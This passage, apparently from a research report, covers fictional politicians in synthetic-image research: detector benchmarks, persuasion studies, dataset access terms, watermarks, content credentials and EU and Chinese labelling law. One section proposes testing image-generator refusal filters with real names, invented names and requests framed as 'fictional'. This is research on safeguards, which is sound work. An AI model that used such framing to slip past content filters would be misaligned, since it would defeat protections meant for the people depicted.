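*REALIS* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how much each factor matters. Its dataset contains 1.43 million real and generated images, with fakes from 42 text-to-image models. The researchers based each prompt on a real picture so that a detector could not succeed just by learning that fakes and photographs show different subjects.

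The table gives ROC-AUC scores for three detectors fine-tuned on REALIS. ROC-AUC is the chance that a detector gives a random fake a higher suspicion score than a random real picture, so 50 per cent is no better than guessing. The "expert" set contains high-quality fakes from harder generators, alongside real pictures that closely resemble them. The processed versions have up to five kinds of alteration, such as compression, blurring and cropping.

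| Detector | Test set, clean | Test set, processed | Expert set, clean | Expert set, processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFD | 92.8% | 86.3% | 82.3% | 75.2% |
| DIRE | 97.3% | 77.9% | 86.9% | 65.7% |
| RINE | 96.3% | 72.2% | 85.1% | 63.4% |

Processing alone lowered RINE's score by 24 points, and the harder set alone lowered it by 11. UFD's score fell more on the harder set than it did with processing. Without fine-tuning on REALIS, RINE scored 97.3 per cent on GenImage, an older benchmark, but only 44.3 per cent on the processed expert set.

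Matching the subject matter and appearance of real and generated pictures had a much smaller effect. When Gushchin and colleagues did this while building the expert set, the average score of existing detectors fell from 82.6 to 80.9 per cent. Keeping only the hardest generators then lowered it to 72.3 per cent. Some of that second drop was inevitable, since they chose those generators for being hard. But the generator also mattered more than the type of content in another comparison, where average scores differed by about 31 points between the easiest and hardest of seven generators and by only 5 points between types of content.

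Images from new generators are not always harder to detect. Playground v2.5 was absent from the training data, yet its images were among the easiest to detect in the test set. Results for one generator may not apply to the next, so a benchmark needs a range of recent generators.

REALIS defines its content types by subject matter, so the 5-point difference does not directly compare fictional with real events. None of these three datasets pairs an invented politician with a real one while keeping the generator and processing the same. If a detector relies on traces in the pixels, replacing a real face with an invented one should make little difference. The swap may matter more for a vision-language model, which could recognise a real politician and flag the event as one that never happened. Fakes from real campaigns also often combine genuine and synthetic parts, and a fully generated scene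 doesn't test whether a detector can handle such composites.

### Invented politicians in studies of persuasion

Suppose researchers want to know how much a fake picture of a politician taking a bribe harms his reputation. If they invent the politician, participants will have only the picture to judge him by. A real politician has a record, supporters who may dismiss the picture, and opponents who may believe it at once. The invented politician is suitable for studying first impressions, but the results may not show how settled opinions change.

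Studies of invented politicians could overstate or understate the harm that false pictures do to real ones. A false picture might do more harm to an invented politician, because viewers know nothing good about him to weigh against it. It might do more harm to a real politician whom many viewers already distrust. Giving the invented politician a party would evoke some of voters' loyalty and hostility, but not their memories of what a real politician has done.

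The experiments on labels and warnings by Wittenberg and colleagues and by Clark and Lewandowsky don't settle whether findings from fictional data hold for real cases, because neither study was designed to compare invented politicians with real ones. The ethical case for fictional material holds even if people react to it differently than they do to real material.

In a direct test, researchers would show participants the same scene and accusation, changing only whether the politician is real. They would also record each participant's party and prior opinion of the real politician. Half the participants would see a false accusation against a real person, so the researchers would need to choose a mild one and correct it afterwards. Even a small study would help show which findings about invented politicians apply to real ones.

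### Invented politicians in tests of refusals

Results from fictional and real cases are more likely to differ when researchers test what image generators refuse to draw. A filter that checks for the names of real politicians will not catch an invented one, so a test with only invented politicians would miss the filter and could make a generator look more permissive than it is. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's first test does not measure the size of this effect, because its requests about candidates and its requests about voting differed in subject as well as in whether they named anyone.

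Describing a request as fictional may also change the result, as it sometimes did when the Brennan Center tested ChatGPT. Researchers could measure both effects by submitting each request in three versions: with a real politician's name, with an invented name alone, and with the same invented name described as fictional. Comparing the first two would show how much the protection depends on the name, and comparing the last two would show the effect of the word "fictional".

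## Access limits, watermarks, labels and the law

A dataset of invented people can still contain accidental lookalikes of real people, and anyone who copies its pictures can give them false captions. Many developers therefore also limit who can download the pictures or label them as synthetic, and companies that run image generators embed hidden marks in their output. China has required some of these marks by law since 2025, and the European Union has since 2026.

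### Three sets of release terms

MDSM, the dataset introduced in *The Coherence Trap*, depicts real people. Its 441,423 samples come from news photographs published by five outlets, including the Guardian and the BBC. In one example, the developers replaced Donald Trump's face with that of the Irish politician Micheál Martin and changed the name in the text to match. Because a leak could harm real people, the release terms are strict. Researchers must pass vetting and sign an agreement, and the developers can withdraw access if they find evidence of misuse. The distributed pictures carry conspicuous watermarks, and the developers do not release the high-quality originals or the prompts. They also left out images of minors.

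*SynCred-Bench* describes a two-part release plan for its collection of generated notices, receipts and screenshots. Anyone could download the documentation, the evaluation code and the tested models' answers, but only researchers who sign an agreement would receive all the images and prompts. The agreement would forbid fraud, impersonation, public redistribution and training systems to produce misleading documents. The paper also recommends checking each applicant's identity and intentions. However, its abstract directs readers to GitHub for the code and data, so it is unclear from the plan alone how much of the dataset is restricted in practice.

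Kamali and colleagues put HumanCentric-Scenes-AI on Hugging Face under a Creative Commons licence for non-commercial use, and they mention no vetting.

| | MDSM | SynCred-Bench | HumanCentric-Scenes-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Real people in news photographs, many of them altered | Invented claims in realistic documents and screenshots | Mostly invented people, plus 27 edited photographs |
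| Access to pictures | Vetted researchers who sign an agreement | Researchers who sign an agreement, with identity and intent checks recommended | Download under a non-commercial licence |
| Marks | Visible watermarks and metadata tags | Labels in the accompanying records | An "ai_generated" entry in a separate file |
| Prompts | Withheld | Shared under the agreement | Published where recorded |
| Stated bans | Any use other than research | Deception, fraud, redistribution and similar uses | Implying that the synthetic people are real; training generators |

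The ban on implying that the people are real covers false captions, but it deters only people who read the terms and care about breaking them. Someone who finds a copied picture on social media has never seen the terms. A signed agreement is a stronger deterrent because it gives the developers a name and an institution to contact.

### What restricted access gains and costs

Gated access means releasing a dataset only to approved users who accept conditions. It makes a leak less likely, but this protection weakens as the number of users grows. If each user independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the data, the chance of at least one leak is about 10 per cent with ten users and about 87 per cent with 200. Withdrawing a user's access after a leak stops them from downloading more data but doesn't recover the leaked copies.

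Gating prevents more harm when the pictures show real people. In the earlier example of a mayor at a flood shelter, suppose gating cuts the chance of a leak from 100 to 10 per cent. This would prevent 22.5 units of expected harm if the picture showed a real mayor, but only 0.9 units if the mayor and the town were invented. Gating would inconvenience other researchers equally in both cases.

A visible watermark can still help after a leak because it stays in the picture unless someone crops it out. But it also covers part of the image and changes the pixels that detection software examines. Researchers who receive only marked, lower-quality copies of MDSM may be unable to reproduce the average accuracy of 88.2 per cent that its developers reported for their detector. SynCred-Bench could not use visible labels because they would reveal the answers to its test, and its developers also discarded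 pictures in which the generator had drawn a disclaimer.

Withholding prompts also prevents other researchers from repeating the procedure with a newer generator or finding out whether the results depend on how the developers worded their requests. For MDSM, it improves safety only modestly and mainly hinders less skilled forgers, because the paper lists the face-swapping programs and the language model that its developers used.

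Publishing everything doesn't guarantee that others can reproduce a dataset. Kamali and colleagues released their prompts where they had recorded them, but for 53 of the 85 pictures in the style of security footage, the prompt doesn't specify a Midjourney version, so a researcher who enters the same words today may get quite different pictures.

The two-part plan for SynCred-Bench is a reasonable compromise. Outsiders can use the models' answers to recalculate the published scores without access to images such as forged receipts, but they would still have to apply for the images to check whether they were fair tests.

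### How content credentials work

Content credentials are signed records of how a file was made and edited. They follow a standard from C2PA, a coalition of technology and media companies. When a generator that supports the standard produces a picture, its software writes a record that can include the program's name and the time. The software adds a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the picture's data, then signs the record with a secret key and attaches it to the file. An editing program can later add its own signed entry.

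Anyone with compatible software can read the record. The software checks the signature against the signer's public certificate and recalculates the hash. If someone has altered the picture without adding an entry, the hashes will not match.

The record is easy to lose, even by accident. Wu and colleagues point out that it can disappear when a platform re-encodes an upload, or when someone converts the file to another format or takes a screenshot. A screenshot is a new file that shows the same picture, and nothing requires the screenshot software to copy the old record into it. Readers can therefore infer almost nothing from a missing record, since most genuine photographs don't have one.

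### How hidden watermarks work

A hidden watermark is a signal in the pixels themselves. In a simple textbook version, a secret key determines a pattern of +1s and −1s, one for each pixel, and the software adds a faint copy of the pattern to the picture:

$$y_i = x_i + \alpha w_i$$

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is the original brightness of pixel *i*, measured from the picture's average, *w<sub>i</sub>* is the pattern and *α* is the strength of the mark. A detector with the same key multiplies each pixel by its place in the pattern and averages the results:

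$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i w_i$$

The score *s* is close to *α* in a marked picture and close to 0 in an unmarked one, where the positive and negative terms nearly cancel out. Suppose the mark changes each pixel by 1 on a scale of 0 to 255, and pixels typically differ from the average by 50. The score of an unmarked picture with a million pixels typically differs from 0 by 0.05, so a score near 1 is clear evidence of a mark. For an unmarked fragment of 10,000 pixels, the typical difference is 0.5, and about one such fragment in 44 would score 1 or more by chance.

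Commercial watermarks are more elaborate, but they also spread the signal across many pixels. This is why a watermark can survive a screenshot that discards the content credentials. Compression, resizing and cropping weaken it, although SynCred-Bench notes that recent methods withstand all three increasingly well. People can also remove watermarks deliberately, so a picture without one may still be synthetic.

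Reading a hidden watermark requires a matching detector. A journalist with a picture from an unknown source may have to try several companies' tools, and a negative result from one doesn't rule out the other companies' generators. According to Wu and colleagues, OpenAI pairs content credentials with SynthID, Google's watermark, in ChatGPT Images 2.5. Using both makes sense because the credentials hold more detail and the watermark is harder to lose.

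### What a mark of origin leaves open

Both techniques provide evidence about where a file came from, but neither shows whether its caption is true. If a camera signs a genuine photograph of a flood, the signature stays valid even when someone presents the photograph as a flood in another country. A newspaper can also publish a generated reconstruction of a real accident with an accurate caption, and the watermark will show only that the picture is synthetic.

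A watermark on a fictional dataset's picture of an invented mayor shows that a generator made the picture, but not that the mayor is fictional. Someone could admit that the picture is "an AI reconstruction" and still falsely claim that a real mayor turned the victims away.

Labels that people can read have the same limitation. In its *Contribution to the European Commission’s consultation on the draft guidelines* (2026), the think tank Interface observed that a harmless picture gets the same label as a potentially misleading deepfake. It also argued that disclosure alone is not enough to justify trust in AI systems. The experiments on labels partly support that caution, because warnings reduced belief in false claims but did not eliminate it.

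### What EU law requires of generators

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of generators to mark their output so that software can recognise it. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), providers must also make a means of detection available to people who may see the output, so a watermark that only its owner can read would not be enough.

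The Commission wants providers to use detectors based on public industry standards, ideally ones that run on a person's own device. Until such standards exist for watermarks, providers may use their own detectors as long as these work with other companies' systems. Marks in metadata, which are less robust, will suffice only in narrow cases, such as a car navigation system whose output cannot leave the vehicle.

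Meding and Sorge argued in *What constitutes a Deep Fake?* (2024) that a mark readable only by machines would be deceptive, and that Article 50 as a whole therefore requires something people can see. The Commission instead decided that providers meet their marking duty if a person who chooses to check a picture gets a clear answer from the detector. Viewers who don't think to check therefore depend on a separate duty to label deepfakes.

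That duty falls on deployers, meaning people or organisations that use an AI system for professional purposes. They must label deepfakes so that viewers can notice the label without a special tool. *EU AI Act* (2026), a guide by the law firm Orrick, mentions "AI-generated" icons that the Commission has proposed. A notice in a manual or in terms of use that few people read doesn't count as clear. By that standard, saying in a dataset's documentation that its people are fictional would not be enough to label the pictures. A deployer or provider that breaks the rules may be fined up to €15 million or, for a company, 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

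### When an invented person counts as a deepfake

The AI Act's definition of a deepfake is wider than the common one. Article 3(60) covers AI-generated or manipulated images, audio and video that resemble "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. On an ordinary reading, a portrait of someone who doesn't exist might fall outside this definition.

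The Commission disagrees. In its July 2026 guidelines, it treats a subject as "existing" if it resembles something that "exists, can plausibly exist or could have plausibly existed in reality", and it includes realistic AI-generated avatars and personas among "persons". It reasons that such content can be a major source of deception whether or not its subject exists. A photorealistic picture of an invented mayor in an invented town can therefore be a deepfake.

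Most of the Commission's examples of deepfakes involve real people, such as a politician giving a speech or two professional footballers in front of what looks like a stadium. But the Commission also includes a realistic synthetic influencer who tests a sponsored product and simulated shoppers in a video styled like a teleshopping channel, neither of which requires a real person's likeness.

The Commission's examples of content that is not a deepfake include a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower, mice arguing about cheese in an advertisement, a cartoon based on an existing picture of a historical event, and invented forests and castles in video games. It excludes scenes that defy nature only if they have no potential to mislead, so the subtler scenes in CF-World might still count as deepfakes.

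Of the four versions of the flood-shelter picture, only the walrus on a cloud clearly falls outside the definition. A picture can still need a label even if the people in it are invented.

Realism alone doesn't make a picture a deepfake. The deployer must also consider the message, the setting and the people likely to see it, including children and others who may be easier to mislead. A film set against a generated prairie may fall outside the definition because film-goers don't expect the background to be authentic, but a documentary using the same prairie might fall within it. A picture can be a deepfake even if the deployer doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

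However, deployers don't have to consider how third parties may spread a picture beyond its foreseeable audience. The Commission gives the example of a deepfake shown only to a website's subscribers. This sensibly limits what deployers must predict, but it leaves out the kind of reposting that turned labelled disaster footage into false news.

### The argument over "existing"

Meding and Sorge had warned in 2024, before the guidelines, that the definition was too vague. They asked whether a generated face must belong to a real person or only be sufficiently similar to real people. They accepted that some link to the real world was necessary, so a photorealistic unicorn would not count. They also noted that a recital, an explanatory passage at the start of the Act, requires the resemblance to be "appreciable", a word missing from the definition. Other scholars thought the difference had no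 practical effect.

The Commission's answer is practical. The false pictures of a boy buried after the Tibet earthquake could mislead viewers whether or not the boy existed. A rule limited to real people would also require regulators to establish whether a face belonged to a real person, which they often couldn't do.

The broad reading makes the word "existing" largely redundant, because content that would falsely appear authentic is nearly always plausible. If lawmakers had wanted to cover every plausible subject, they could have left the word out. This objection deserves some weight, since the penalty for misreading the law may be €15 million.

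Interface quoted an earlier draft of the guidelines, under which a subject only had to resemble something that "can exist", and concluded that anything hypothetically real would need a label. The final version added "plausibly", which rules out remote possibilities but leaves deployers to judge what is plausible.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* notes that the Commission intends them to shape how national authorities enforce the rules. Researchers would be unwise to rely on the narrower reading until a court adopts it. Even then, it would help only with pictures in which everything is invented. It would not cover a fictional writer in a recognisable Lagos market, as in CLEAR, because the market exists.

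### The lighter duty for fictional works

The AI Act relaxes the labelling duty for deepfakes in evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works. Deployers must still disclose that the content is artificial, but they can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The Commission's examples include a film with an actor digitally made to look younger and a satirical picture that places a politician in a humorous scene to criticise a policy.

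A research dataset doesn't qualify as a fictional or creative work merely because its people are invented. The Commission describes fictional works as cultural works with an imaginary but lifelike setting, and it does not regard works with mainly functional or technical motives as creative. Most dataset pictures are made to train or test software. A picture of an invented mayor could be part of a fictional work if it appeared in a film drama, but in a benchmark of news photographs it would serve a technical purpose.

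The fiction must also be evident to the people who see it. Clues include the style of the work, where it appears and what the audience expects. The Commission excludes anything whose nature is ambiguous, and if a deepfake is both informative and creative, the stricter rules apply. It specifically denies the lighter treatment to realistic generated scenes of the Holocaust on social media. Fictional pictures that researchers make to look like news will rarely qualify either.

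### Whether the research exclusion covers a dataset

Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, along with their output. The Commission applies this to deepfakes "used in the context of scientific research", such as in an experiment on whether people can tell an AI voice from a human one. The researchers wouldn't have to tell participants in advance which voice was AI, but they would have to follow the transparency rules if they also offered the system for other purposes.

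It is less clear whether the exclusion covers a published dataset. Researchers usually make the pictures with commercial generators such as Midjourney or GPT Image 2, which were not developed solely for research, so these generators fit the wording of Article 2(6) poorly. The Commission's broader explanation may still cover how researchers use the output. The exclusion seems fairly likely to apply while the pictures stay inside an experiment or are shared between researchers under research-only terms.

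It is weaker once anyone can download the pictures. A non-commercial licence such as the one for HumanCentric-Scenes-AI also permits many uses other than research, including decoration and teaching. If the developers foresee those uses, they may struggle to show that research is the sole purpose. So gated access has a possible legal benefit as well as a practical one. For an open dataset, a visible label on each picture would be safer, provided it didn't ruin the test.

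Researchers outside Europe may have to consider the same question. The guidelines apply the labelling duty to deployers elsewhere who foresee that people in the EU will see their deepfakes, for example because they post them on the open internet. Deployers don't have to go back and label deepfakes made before 2 August 2026, so CLEAR, PEBench and the other datasets from 2024 and 2025 are exempt, though the Commission encourages labelling them anyway. Data protection law and research ethics apply in every case, so the exclusion would not permit a dataset that exposed a real person's records.

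### People outside the labelling duty

The EU's labelling duty often doesn't cover the person who adds a false caption. Someone who only passes on another person's deepfake is not its deployer, and neither is the platform that hosts it. The Commission encourages professional distributors and platforms to preserve existing marks, but the AI Act doesn't oblige them to. Very large platforms have separate duties under the EU's Digital Services Act to reduce risks such as disinformation.

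Private individuals are also exempt when they make deepfakes for purely personal purposes, even if they post them on social media. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the activity becomes professional if the person regularly earns money from it. A creator who makes a living from advertising on generated disaster videos would have to label them, but a viewer who reposted one as breaking news would not. Other laws, such as those on fraud or defamation, may still apply to the viewer.

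China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which took effect on 1 September 2025, cover more of the people involved. They require companies that generate content to put a hidden label in the file's metadata and, where the content could confuse the public, to add a visible one. Platforms must check for the hidden label and warn viewers when they find one, and users must declare synthetic content when they post it. The Measures define synthetic content by how it was made, so they apply whether or not the person shown exists. They do not apply to a genuine photograph or video with a false caption, such as the footage of the Chongqing landslide that one user said came from somewhere else.
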